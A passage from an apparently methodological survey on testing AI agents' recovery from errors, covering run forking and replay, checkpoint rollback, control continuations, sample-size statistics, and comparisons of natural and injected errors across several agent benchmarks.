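Forking can add another source of variation. During the original run, a server may keep its calculations for the earlier text and reuse them at each step. A fork sends the whole history at once, so the server may have to repeat those calculations, and the results can be rounded differently.

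*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature 0. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in all 277,280 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, runs with reuse differed from runs without it on 37.4% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights, and on 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Restoring the server's stored calculations made each kind of run repeatable again, but runs with reuse still differed from runs without it.

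To repeat a run exactly, an experimenter therefore has to control the server as well as the agent's machine. Gonuguntla does not report whether the server reused calculations, so it is unclear how much such reuse contributed to the control forks diverging.

Most recovery experiments need a control, though they don't need exact repetition. Gonuguntla compared runs using a distance that is 0 when their commands are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. After an early change from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B, the average distance from the recorded run was 0.94. But it was 0.67 even when Qwen3-4B continued its own run, so the new model can't account for all of the difference. After an early change from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-4B, the average distance was 0.90, compared with 0.23 when Qwen3-14B continued its own run.

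None of the 359 control forks changed the outcome from failure to success or the reverse. This is weak evidence that outcomes are stable, because the models could solve hardly any of the tasks. On tasks that an agent solves about half the time, small differences could change the result much more often.

### Desktops and live websites

Command-line tasks suit action replay because a command specifies the file it acts on, and the harness can wait for it to finish. A click specifies only a screen position, so if a window opens half a second late, the replayed click lands on whatever is there instead.

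GUI-RobustEval has people check its replays and ReTRACE excludes replays that fail, so both deal with this problem by discarding or correcting cases. In the part that uses deliberate errors, ReTRACE also replays each successful run several times and keeps it only if every replay succeeds. This makes the remaining cases more reliable, but it probably also favours programs that respond at a steady speed.

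Snapshots avoid repeating clicks, but they can disturb the timing too. In video game tests, Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every step without letting the agent go back. The agent still scored higher than it did without snapshots. The pauses may have changed which frames the agent saw and when its actions took effect.

An experimenter often cannot reset a live website. Its prices or layout may have changed by the time the next continuation starts, and replaying an order would place it a second time. A private copy of the website solves these problems if it includes the database and the user accounts.

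### Going back in both context and files: AgentRewind

The machine's state and the agent's history also have to match. *AgentRewind* tests what happens when they don't. Its system lets an agent return to an earlier step of its run. Before every call to the model, the system saves a checkpoint containing the messages so far and the files in the agent's working folder. When the agent goes back, the system restores both and adds a summary of the abandoned attempt. It takes the earlier messages and outputs from the log instead of rerunning the old commands.

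The following results are for GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

| What the system restores | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent can only continue | 62.2 |
| Files and context, with a summary | 87.8 |
| Files only, with a summary | 65.9 |
| Context only, with a summary | 43.9 |
| Files and context, without a summary | 51.2 |

Restoring only the context was much worse than never going back, because the agent then reads a history from before the damage while the damage is still on the machine. An experimenter creates the same mismatch by giving an agent the history up to step 11 and the files from step 40.

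Rolling back without a summary was also worse than continuing. The model ran at temperature 0 and received the same text as before, so it probably often made the same choice again. This condition is a clean control, but it may underestimate how useful rollback is to an agent that has a record of what went wrong.

In one task, the agent had to repair a library and then build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new damaged files that did not match the originals. Another agent started over 26 times. Each restart restored the original files but erased its repairs to the library, and it never completed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step just before it ran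 the catalogue program, kept its repairs and completed the task.

The system also helped after repeated failure. Of 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row, agents that could go back completed 15, while agents that could only continue completed 4. Both groups knew about the failure in advance.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so running processes and remote services stay as they are. Even within that folder, it doesn't restore `.env` files, which often hold passwords and database addresses. If the configuration file in the web service example were a `.env` file, returning to step 11 would leave it overwritten.

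### Effects outside the machine

Restoring a machine does not take back an email or a payment. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or order a second laptop. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents tend to write a different request after a restore, so software that blocks duplicate requests may not catch this.

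Zheng and colleagues propose a program that checks each fork or restore before it takes effect. The program keeps a record of approvals and payments that the agent cannot alter. It uses this record to list the ways the task can still finish within the rules, then removes any that could make a required result impossible. If none remain, it rejects the request and produces a proof that no safe way exists. In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, accepting a request took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds.

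The check is therefore fast, but it needs a lot of information. Every call to an outside service has to pass through the program, and the record has to show which calls refer to the same approval or payment. Zheng and colleagues prove that without this link, a safe situation can look identical to an unsafe one.

Guo and colleagues instead try to undo the outside effects. Before the agent changes a remote database, their system saves the old values of the affected rows, and on a rollback it writes them back in reverse order. It blocks any request it cannot undo. So far it supports only databases, and it assumes nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. On 50 database tasks, the snapshots and undo records together added 3% to the running time.

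This method can return one run to an earlier state, but it does not support ten continuations at once. If they shared a database, each would be exposed to the others' changes, and undoing one run could overwrite the work of another. The system therefore blocks forked copies from using such a database. The experimenter can run the continuations one after another with a rollback in between, or use a database that can give each one a separate branch of the data.

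## Sampling continuations: control runs and how many are needed

A continuation that completes the task proves that success was still possible from the failure state, but not that the agent noticed or repaired the error. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. In some of them, a duplicate payment remained and the task's own tests still passed.

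A success after a hint or a repair also doesn't prove that the hint or repair helped, because some failures are bad luck. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of completing each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of completing each of 50 hard ones. We can expect it to fail 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. If it attempts those 50 tasks again without help, it will complete about 9 of them (4.5 of each kind), or 18%. If it got a useless hint before the second attempt, it would complete the same 18%, and the hint would appear to be the reason.

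### Continuing with the error left in place

The control is a continuation from the same state without the repair. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used this control for multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on a task together. The paper studied "implicit failures", which are local errors that do not decide the outcome on their own, such as a failed download or an unsupported claim.

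The experiment used 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of a system and a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the errors. For each error, the harness restored the state at that step and continued with either the original step or a corrected step written by Gemini. The table shows how often these continuations succeeded. The last column is for runs that had succeeded the first time.

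| System and test | Failed runs, step unchanged (%) | Failed runs, step repaired (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) | Successful runs, step unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0 | 47.2 | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0 |
| MathChat, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0 |
| ChatDev, exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0 | 35.8 | 27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3 |
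| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0 | 51.0 | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0 |
| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42.1 | 49.4 | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3 |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7 |
| MrlX, web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5 | 5.8 | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2 |

On school mathematics, half of the failed runs succeeded after the faulty step was repaired, but 42.1% succeeded with it still in place, so the repair itself may have added nothing. Repair clearly helped in four of the seven combinations, where the interval excludes zero.

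On the exam questions, the unchanged continuations almost always ended the same way as the original run, so luck explains very little of the gain. It is less clear that fixing the error explains it, because fixing errors that supposedly do not decide the outcome should not change it in more than 40% of cases. Huang and colleagues told Gemini to fix only the marked error, but on a multiple-choice question a well-written message can contain most of the answer, so Gemini may have contributed more than a correction. To test this, Gemini could rewrite a correct step from the same run. If that also turned 40% of the failures into successes, the benefit would come from Gemini's help in general.

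The last column shows that runs can also succeed by luck. On GAIA, only 36.7% of the successful runs succeeded again when continued from the same point with nothing changed. An experimenter who tested a harmless change only on successful runs would conclude that it made almost two thirds of them fail. Some of these failures may come from imperfect restoration instead of chance, since the web can change between the original run and the replay. Imperfect restoration also affects the unchanged continuations, as it did Gonuguntla's same-model forks, so they are a better baseline than the recorded outcome.

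### The cost of taking over

Even when nothing has gone wrong, an agent that takes over a half-finished task may do worse than one that worked on it from the start. In the web service example, suppose that an agent continuing its own run from the end of step 11, before the file is overwritten, succeeds 90% of the time. A new agent that receives the machine without the history succeeds 70% of the time from the end of step 11 and 40% of the time from the end of step 15. The takeover accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points between 90% and 40%, and the error accounts for the other 30. An experimenter who never tests a takeover from step 11 would attribute all 50 to the error.

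The split is approximate. Missing history may matter little while everything works but a lot once the agent needs the old database address, so the 30 points include some harm that occurs only when the two problems combine.

If the same model resumes its own run with the full history and an exact copy of the machine, the takeover should barely affect performance, since the model rereads its context before each action anyway. Performance drops when the history is shorter or in a different form, when another model takes over, or when part of the machine's state is missing.

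*ContinuityBench* measures this loss by interrupting ordinary runs that were not selected for failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on Terminal-Bench, AppWorld and tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% after an interruption, a drop of 13.7 points, or about a third. Part of the 57% drop in Letta's Recovery-Bench could therefore come from the takeover, although the models and most of the tasks were different.

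A structured summary alone worked better than the same summary with the full action history in 11 of 18 settings. This is only weak evidence that the extra history does harm, because if both were equally good, the summary alone would still do better in at least 11 settings about 24% of the time. But the result does make it unlikely that adding the full history helps consistently and by a large amount, even when the run was not selected for its mistakes.

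An ordinary run may already contain an error when it is interrupted. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using runs that went on to succeed, so the task could still be finished from the state it restores. It rebuilds the environment at 25%, 50% or 75% of such a run, removes the history and lets Claude Opus 4.8 continue with the remaining steps. The effect of losing the history should depend heavily on the task. In a coding task, the edits are still in the repository, but in a web search everything the agent has learned is in the history, so it has to start over with fewer steps.

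Dokme and colleagues removed the error instead of the history. They used 18 failures on scripted tool-use tasks and ten open models, for a total of 180 continuations. The harness executed a known fix and added it to the history, and the model then continued. Success was 44.4 points higher than when the error remained (95% interval 30.0 to 60.0). It was also 10.6 points higher than on fresh runs, but that interval extends from 2.0 points lower to 25.3 points higher. On these tasks, the error accounted for most of the loss, and taking over an existing run did not visibly lower success. The agents may even have benefited from the work already done.

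The model undid the correction at least once in 20 of the 180 continuations, and 17 ended with the error back in place. Repairing the environment doesn't necessarily change the plan that led to the error.

### High agreement with almost no success

With suitable controls in place, an experimenter can compare several ways of responding to a failure. Xu and colleagues took 12 failures from *Recovery-Bench* and tested three responses: retry the task, verify the current result, or replace the agent. Three GPT-5.6 models, called Luna, Terra and Sol, ran each response eight times from each failure:

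$$12 \times 3 \times 3 \times 8 = 864 \text{ runs}$$

They used the first four repeats to choose the best response and the other four to measure how well it worked. Separating the two matters because the best result in a small sample is usually partly luck. If three responses each succeed 10% of the time and an experimenter runs each one four times, the highest observed success rate will average 22%.

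Xu and colleagues also measured agreement, which is how often the same response comes out best in two separate sets of runs. Responses that tie for first place all count as best, and the two sets of runs agree only if their best responses are exactly the same.

| Model | Agreement, 1 run per response (%) | Agreement, 4 runs per response (%) | Success, chosen from 1 run (%) | Success, chosen from 4 runs (%) |
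|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 85.4 | 66.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Terra | 77.6 | 58.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Sol | 73.4 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Luna had the lowest success rate, but its two sets of runs agreed most often on which response was best. With one run per response, all of this agreement came from cases in which every run failed. Retrying, verifying and replacing each scored zero in both sets, so both sets produced the same three-way tie for best, which counts as perfect agreement.

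To see how strong this effect is, suppose all three responses succeed with the same probability $p$. Two runs of one response have the same outcome with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and this has to happen for all three. The two sets also agree if everything succeeds in one and everything fails in the other, because both are three-way ties. The chance of agreement is therefore

$$\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]^3 + 2\left[p(1-p)\right]^3$$

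This is 94% when $p$ is 1% or 99%, 55% when it is 10% or 90%, and 16% when it is 50%, so high agreement can occur either because everything works or because nothing does.

Agreement falls from left to right in the table because more runs break the ties. The fall doesn't mean that recovery became less reliable. In a separate experiment on planning tasks, Terra's agreement fell from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of runs per response rose from one to four, while its success rate stayed at about 76%.

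The same ambiguity remains even when one response is truly better. The possible results of running responses A and B once each show why success chances of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same wins and ties as 0.2 and 0.1:

| Result | A succeeds 90%, B 80% | A succeeds 20%, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| B wins | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Tie | 0.74 | 0.74 |

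The probabilities match in every row, so they also match over any number of independent rounds. But the average success rate is 85% in one situation and 15% in the other.

Xu and colleagues call agreement a widely used measure and associate it with Recovery-Bench. But Letta's published scores are the share of tasks each model completed, so they do not have this problem.

### When runs fail before the verifier

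The success rates in this experiment are also hard to interpret, because most of the runs never reached the verifier.

| What happened | Runs | Successes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier scored the run | 364 | 46 | 12.6 |
| The model broke the harness's protocol | 487 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The connection between model and harness was invalid | 13 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All runs | 864 | 47 | 5.4 |

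The overall rate of 5.4% includes protocol failures as failures to recover. This is reasonable for measuring how well these models work in this harness. But a model that could repair the machine but sends its command in the wrong format gets the same score as one that cannot diagnose the fault.

Leaving out the protocol failures more than doubles the rate, to 12.6%, but this figure may also be biased. Models may break the protocol more often on long or confusing failures, which would mean the runs that reached the verifier were easier. If Luna broke the protocol more often than Sol, part of the difference between their scores would come from formatting. Both rates are also somewhat generous, since any score above zero counted as a success.

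Recovery tests are especially prone to this problem because they give a model a history it may not have written, in a format it may not normally use. Dokme and colleagues had 49 continuations in which the server rejected the restored history before the model could act, or the model returned no message. Twelve were from Llama-3.1-8B, whose message format does not accept several tool calls at once. Counting such errors as failed recoveries makes recovery look harder than it is, because fresh runs do not depend on a restored history.

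Dokme and colleagues also counted these cases as failures but reported them separately. These cases and 14 runs that could not be verified made up 1.1% of the continuations, so how they are counted hardly affects the result. In the GPT-5.6 experiment, protocol failures made up 56%, so the result depends largely on how they are counted. Fresh runs of the same models in the same harness would help show whether the protocol was difficult in general or only after a failure.

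### How many continuations one comparison needs

Xu and colleagues give a rule for deciding when one response is reliably better than the others at a given failure. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If an experimenter runs a response $n$ times, the chance that its observed success rate is off by $r$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2nr^2}$$

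For three responses, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most three times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

$$6e^{-2nr^2}=0.05, \qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{2n}}$$

In the worst case, the leader's observed rate is too high by $r$ and the runner-up's is too low by $r$. The leader is therefore reliably best only if the observed gap is larger than $2r$:

$$\text{gap} > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 120}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{9.575}{n}}$$

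With the eight repeats in the GPT-5.6 experiment, the gap would have to exceed 1.09, so no response could have won under the rule, even if it had succeeded all eight times and the other two had always failed. A win requires at least ten runs per response.

The table compares this rule with a conventional calculation for two responses. The conventional calculation uses a 5% significance level, accepts a 20% chance of missing a real difference, and assumes success rates on either side of 50%.

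| Gap in success rate | Runs per response, Hoeffding rule | Runs per response, conventional calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 240 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 958 | 389 |
| 0.06 | 2,660 | 1,087 |

The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. At a dollar per run, close to what Ganz and colleagues paid in their handoff experiments, running each of three responses 2,660 times would cost about $8,000 for a single failure.

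The Hoeffding column gives the minimum number of runs needed for the gap that the experimenter observes. If the true gap is 0.40, the observed gap will often be smaller, so 60 runs will often not be enough. In simulations with a true gap of 0.40, Xu and colleagues found a winner 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per response and 97.9% of the time with 128. With a true gap of 0.06, they almost never found one, even with 512 runs.

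Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious because it holds for any success rates, including those near 50%, where outcomes vary most. If one response succeeds 2% of the time and another 8%, the conventional calculation requires only about 200 runs of each to detect the difference. An experimenter who can roughly predict the success rates should therefore use those predictions to plan the test.

These figures also apply to one failure at a time. Most experimenters want to know which response works better across many failures, which does not require finding a winner at each one. They can then spread the total number of runs over different failures, but how they spread them makes a large difference.

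### Repeats from one failure are not independent cases

Eight continuations from each of 12 failures give 96 results, but these contain much less information than one continuation from each of 96 failures would. If the first continuation from a failure succeeds, the failure is probably easy to repair, and the other seven are more likely to succeed too.

The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results from one failure are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between failures:

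$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of } V(s_i)}{\bar V(1-\bar V)}$$

As before, $V(s_i)$ is the chance of success from failure state $s_i$, and $\bar V$ is its average. The correlation is 0 if every failure is equally hard, and 1 if every continuation from a given failure ends the same way. If agents recover 15% of the time from half of the failures and 85% of the time from the other half, the correlation is about 0.5.

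With $m$ failures and $k$ continuations from each, the number of independent results that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For 12 failures, 8 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5, the results are equivalent to $96/4.5$, or about 21, independent results. If the recovery rate is 40%, its standard error is 10.6 points, compared with 5 points for 96 independent results. More repeats would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $12/0.5=24$ independent results.

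The same 96 runs are worth much more when they cover more failures:

| Failures | Continuations from each | Independent results, correlation 0.5 | Independent results, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| 24 | 4 | 38 | 28 |
| 48 | 2 | 64 | 53 |
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3-8B continued 96 times from each of 12 checkpoints in ranking, path-finding and filtering tasks. It gave the right answer every time from two checkpoints, never from six, and 91, 88, 67 and 54 times from the other four, which implies a correlation of about 0.8. These tasks were much simpler than those on Terminal-Bench, so the correlation there could be quite different.

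The effect also appears in the results for Sol, whose success rate of 8.3% is based on up to 144 runs. If these runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 13%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 12 failures at random, keeping all the runs from each failure together, and obtained an interval of 0% to 19.6%.

Different failures can also be related. Dokme and colleagues ran three continuations from each of 18 failures on customer-service tasks, which gave 54 results for each model and level of help. The 18 failures came from only 14 tasks. Failures on the same task share its instructions, tools and difficulty, so they drew whole tasks at random when calculating their intervals.

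At temperature 0, repeated runs can differ, as Gonuguntla's experiment showed, but many will be close copies and add little. Dokme and colleagues used temperature 0 when they ran an open model once from each failure, and 0.7 when they ran it repeatedly.

Repeats are more useful for comparing a remedy with a control. If the experimenter runs both from the same failures, differences in difficulty between failures cancel out. Suppose there are 12 failures, each continued eight times with the remedy and eight times without, with a success rate near 40% and a correlation of 0.5 between continuations of the same failure. If the remedy helps about equally everywhere, the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 points. With a different set of 12 failures on each side, it would be 15 points. But if the remedy helps with some kinds of failure and not others, the experimenter again needs more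 failures to estimate its average benefit.

The best number of repeats also depends on cost, because each new failure has to be found, checked and restored. If this costs $c_f$ and one continuation costs $c_c$, the most precise estimate of the recovery rate for a fixed budget comes from about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_c}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

continuations per failure. If preparing a failure costs as much as nine continuations, the best number is 3 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1 or 2 with a correlation of 0.8. Eight repeats would make sense at a correlation of 0.5 only if preparing a failure cost as much as 64 continuations. That is possible when experts spend 20 minutes annotating each run and the continuations are short, but not when the harness simply hands over the final state of a failed run, as in Recovery-Bench.

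## Natural and injected errors compared

Much of the work in a recovery test is finding and checking natural failures. An experimenter who injects an error avoids most of this work because they already know which step is wrong. But injected errors are a useful substitute only if agents respond to them in much the same way as to natural ones.

### What injection offers and what it leaves out

Injecting errors also lets the experimenter control their severity. In the web service example, a script could delete the database address but leave a backup, delete the backup too, or also stop the old service that holds the address in memory. The task and timing stay the same, so a difference in recovery comes from the amount of damage. With natural failures, the experimenter can't control how much damage the agents do.

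A script can also inject an error into an easy task. If an agent normally completes a task nine times out of ten and usually fails it with the error injected, the error is almost certainly responsible. Dokme and colleagues describe a benchmark, UndoBench, that uses this advantage. It withholds confirmation after an action that changes something, and reports recovery only for tasks the agent completes without this fault.

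Natural errors also come with the reasoning that led to them. When a script injects an error by deleting the address, the history contains no faulty reasoning behind the error, so the agent that continues the run may accept more easily that something is wrong.

Many injected errors are also easier to notice, such as a function that stops working or a missing confirmation. Dokme and colleagues contrast these with an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message. A script could inject that less obvious error too, but the experimenter has to think of it first, and may not think of the errors that agents make.

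Bu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in training data. They compared the failures of 12 computer-use agents with the errors in three datasets, two of human demonstrations and one with artificially added errors. The errors in the datasets were mostly simple slips that were visible at once. The agents more often misjudged the plan or their own progress, and their errors could take several steps to show.

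Natural errors also occur in successful runs, so experimenters can find them on easier tasks too. Dokme and colleagues searched both successful and failed runs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. However, experimenters have to find natural errors, while a script can inject one wherever they need it.

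### A benchmark that mixes the two

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests models on 10,626 cases that include both natural and injected errors. In each case, a model receives the latest results and a plan of tool calls, some of which can run at the same time. It has to explain what went wrong and revise the plan. Some of the errors come from real runs. Guan and colleagues inserted the rest, which are of 14 types, into correct runs. Level 1 cases have errors only in the latest round, while Level 2 cases have errors that spread or accumulate over several rounds.

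| Level | Natural cases | Injected cases | Natural share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1,421 | 2,612 | 35.2 |
| Level 2 | 1,391 | 5,202 | 21.1 |
| Both | 2,812 | 7,814 | 26.5 |

Guan and colleagues report scores by level and by error type, but not separately for natural and injected errors, so their results can't show which kind is harder. Comparing the two levels doesn't help, because Level 2 has both more complicated errors and a smaller share of natural ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 69.2 out of 100 on Level 1 and 66.9 on Level 2, and either difference could have contributed to the drop.

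Guan and colleagues also counted the errors that GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 made in real runs. The most common were parameters of the wrong type, invalid parameter values, redundant tool calls and missing tool calls. They report that larger models with stronger reasoning made fewer errors. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the result is better read as a comparison of weaker and stronger models.

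The test set does not follow these natural frequencies. The four most common errors make up 31.4% of the Level 1 cases, barely more than the 28.6% they would have if all 14 types were equally common. About a tenth of the Level 1 cases are empty responses or timeouts, which are often the tool's fault. An average score therefore measures how well a model handles a broad list of errors, which may differ from how well it handles the errors it actually makes.

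The scores by error type suggest that a fair comparison would have to control for how often natural and injected errors produce error messages. On Level 1, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 for diagnosing a missing parameter but only 31.9 for diagnosing a redundant call. DeepSeek-V4-flash, a much stronger model, scored 81.8 and 69.3. A missing parameter usually produces an error message, while a redundant call usually runs without one. If the injected errors in a test produce more error messages than the natural ones, agents may recover from them more often for that reason alone.

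### Injecting errors into runs that succeeded

ReTRACE's main test set uses injected errors, unlike its restart experiment, because the test set measures whether an agent can return the machine to an earlier state. Matching screenshots alone can't confirm this, so Bang and colleagues start from a successful run. After the agent tries to restore the earlier state, the harness replays the rest of that run. The agent succeeds if the task then passes its verifier and the screenshots match. A failed run would not work for this test because replaying its remaining actions would normally lead to failure even from a perfectly restored state.

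They built and used each case as follows:

1. A model completes a task, and the harness replays its actions three times. The run stays in the set only if all three replays succeed.
2. The harness replays the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state.
3. The same model, with instructions to go off course, takes one or two steps in the short version of the test and five in the long version.
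4. The agent has a limited number of steps to return to the target state.
5. The harness checks the screenshot and replays the remaining actions.

The three replays don't remove every unreliable recording, because one that works 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of passing all three. Another advantage of starting from successful runs is that the model has already shown it can complete the task.

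However, the replay requirement excludes many cases. On OSWorld, 70% of the candidate starting points from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs passed, compared with only 18% of those from UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs. The mix of tasks also changes. Tasks that involve several applications make up 23.7% of the original set but only 9.2% of EvoCUA-32B's final cases, while presentation tasks rise from 14.9% to 38.3%. Part of this shift comes from which tasks EvoCUA-32B could complete in the first place. Each model has its own set of cases, so a difference between two models' scores may also reflect different tasks.

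The injected errors are extreme. Bang and colleagues told the model not to make "a minor mistake" and to choose an action unrelated to the task that changes the screen completely. They then removed cases where the screen still looked too similar to the target. An agent working on a spreadsheet might therefore end up in another application, whereas a natural error might be sorting column C instead of column D. Edits to the wrong target were among the hardest errors to recover from in GUI-RobustEval, but this set can include few errors of that kind.

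Even with such conspicuous errors, agents rarely returned to the target state unless someone told them to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0% of cases with up to 2 steps, and in 6.4% with up to 10. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps do not solve the problem. But an agent with 10 steps may close the wrong application and then continue the task, moving past the target state. The test counts this as a failure, although a user would be happy with it. The scores therefore measure how often agents undo a change, and may underestimate how often they could still complete the task.

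### Changing only what the agent sees

Researchers can also inject an error without changing the environment. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. A quarter of the way through a run, the harness replaced the current observation with an older one or with a message that no observation was available. The agent then had outdated or missing information, but the simulated house was unchanged, so there was nothing to repair.

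| What the agent saw | Success without help, 75 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct observation | 81.3 |
| The observation from one action earlier | 68.0 |
| The observation from two actions earlier | 60.0 |
| No observation | 72.0 |

The agent failed more tasks when the information was older, so varying its age controlled the severity of the error. An observation from two actions earlier did more harm than no observation, perhaps because an agent can tell when information is missing but not when it is out of date. This explanation is tentative because the gap is only nine tasks, but it fits the difference between silent and visible errors in ParaRecover.

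Xiao and colleagues then tested a remedy, an extra "look" action that fetches the current observation. From the same point in each run, one copy continued as before and the other looked first. On another 106 tasks, when the observation was two actions old, looking immediately turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was correct, looking turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. An experimenter who collected only failed runs would have missed the harm to runs in which nothing was wrong.

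The information gained by looking again explains little of the benefit. In a further set of 67 tasks, looking again four actions after the error rescued 10 runs. When the harness performed the same action but hid the result from the agent, 8 of those 10 runs still succeeded. The interruption alone may have been enough to change what the agent did next.

The paired runs also provided training data for a program that decides when the agent should look again. Across 300 test runs, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% and never intervened when the observation was correct. The test used only the same kinds of injected errors, though, so it is unclear whether the program would help with natural ones. An agent that overwrites a configuration file damages the machine and may also form a false belief about it. A new observation could correct the belief, but the agent would still have to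 repair the file.

### Evidence from training

Training experiments can also compare sources of errors. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times, each time on 100,000 examples that were mostly or entirely ordinary steps from human demonstrations. In one version, 10,000 of the examples showed recoveries from human errors, and in another, 10,000 showed recoveries from agents' errors.

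| Recovery examples | OSWorld success (%) | Success in all four repeats (%) | GUI-RobustEval success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| From human errors | 16.1 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| From agents' errors | 18.8 | 11.6 | 19.5 |

Training on recoveries from human errors barely helped, while training on recoveries from agents' errors helped on all three measures. Both kinds of error were natural, so this result doesn't compare natural errors with injected ones. The agents' errors also came from three models other than the one being trained. The two sets of recoveries differ in other ways as well, including the tasks and the fact that the agents received advice based on other attempts. The OSWorld gain of 2.7 points amounts to about 10 of 369 tasks. The gain on GUI-RobustEval is larger, which makes sense because its failures also come from agents.

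*ReTerm* applied the idea to command-line tasks, using failures of the model being trained. Qwen3.5-9B attempted the tasks, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from the states where Qwen3.5-9B had failed. Filtering left about 10,000 successful recoveries. *ReTerm* used 6,000 of them for fine-tuning and took tasks from the rest for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and the verifier scores the results.

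| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning that includes the model's own failures | 34.8 |

The difference between the last two rows is about 6 of 89 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The fully trained model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where there is no environment to repair, so some of the gain probably comes from better general reasoning.

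*ReTerm* argues that hand-crafted errors may not match the errors agents make naturally, and criticises an earlier method, TermiGen, for using them. However, its experiment doesn't include a version trained on injected errors. TermiGen's own model scored 19.3% on the same test, but it differs from ReTerm's model in size and training, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to the source of the errors.

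Even a well-controlled training gain would be only indirect evidence about tests, because training also depends on the variety and number of examples and the quality of the recoveries. When Bu and colleagues increased the share of recovery examples in their own data from 10% to 30%, OSWorld success fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, although the errors came from the same source. Injected errors that make poor training data could still rank models correctly in a test, for example if every model recovered from 30 percentage points more injected errors than natural ones. Finding out whether they do requires testing the same models on both kinds of error.

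### A matched experiment

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has already done half of the necessary experiment. It located the first error in runs by phone agents and restored each run to just before and just after that error. On the larger of its two test sets (312 cases), 16 agents completed an average of 48.3% of tasks from just before the error and 42.1% from just after. The gap may be this small because *AndroidFlux* counts any step that fails to advance the task as an error, even a harmless one, and because an agent that starts before the error can make it again.

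An experimenter could add injected errors to this design:

1. Find a natural error and restore the state just before it.
2. Make three copies. Replay the natural error in the first, execute a chosen error of the same type in the second, and leave the third unchanged.
3. To test a greater error depth, let the source model continue for the same number of steps in the first two copies.
4. Give each copy to the same recovering model with the same remaining budget, and sample several continuations.

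Comparing each of the first two copies with the third, error-free copy shows how much each error hurts the agent's performance. Comparing the first two with each other shows whether natural errors are harder to recover from. All three copies share the same task and earlier steps, so differences in task difficulty don't affect these comparisons. Either both errors should produce a warning or neither should.

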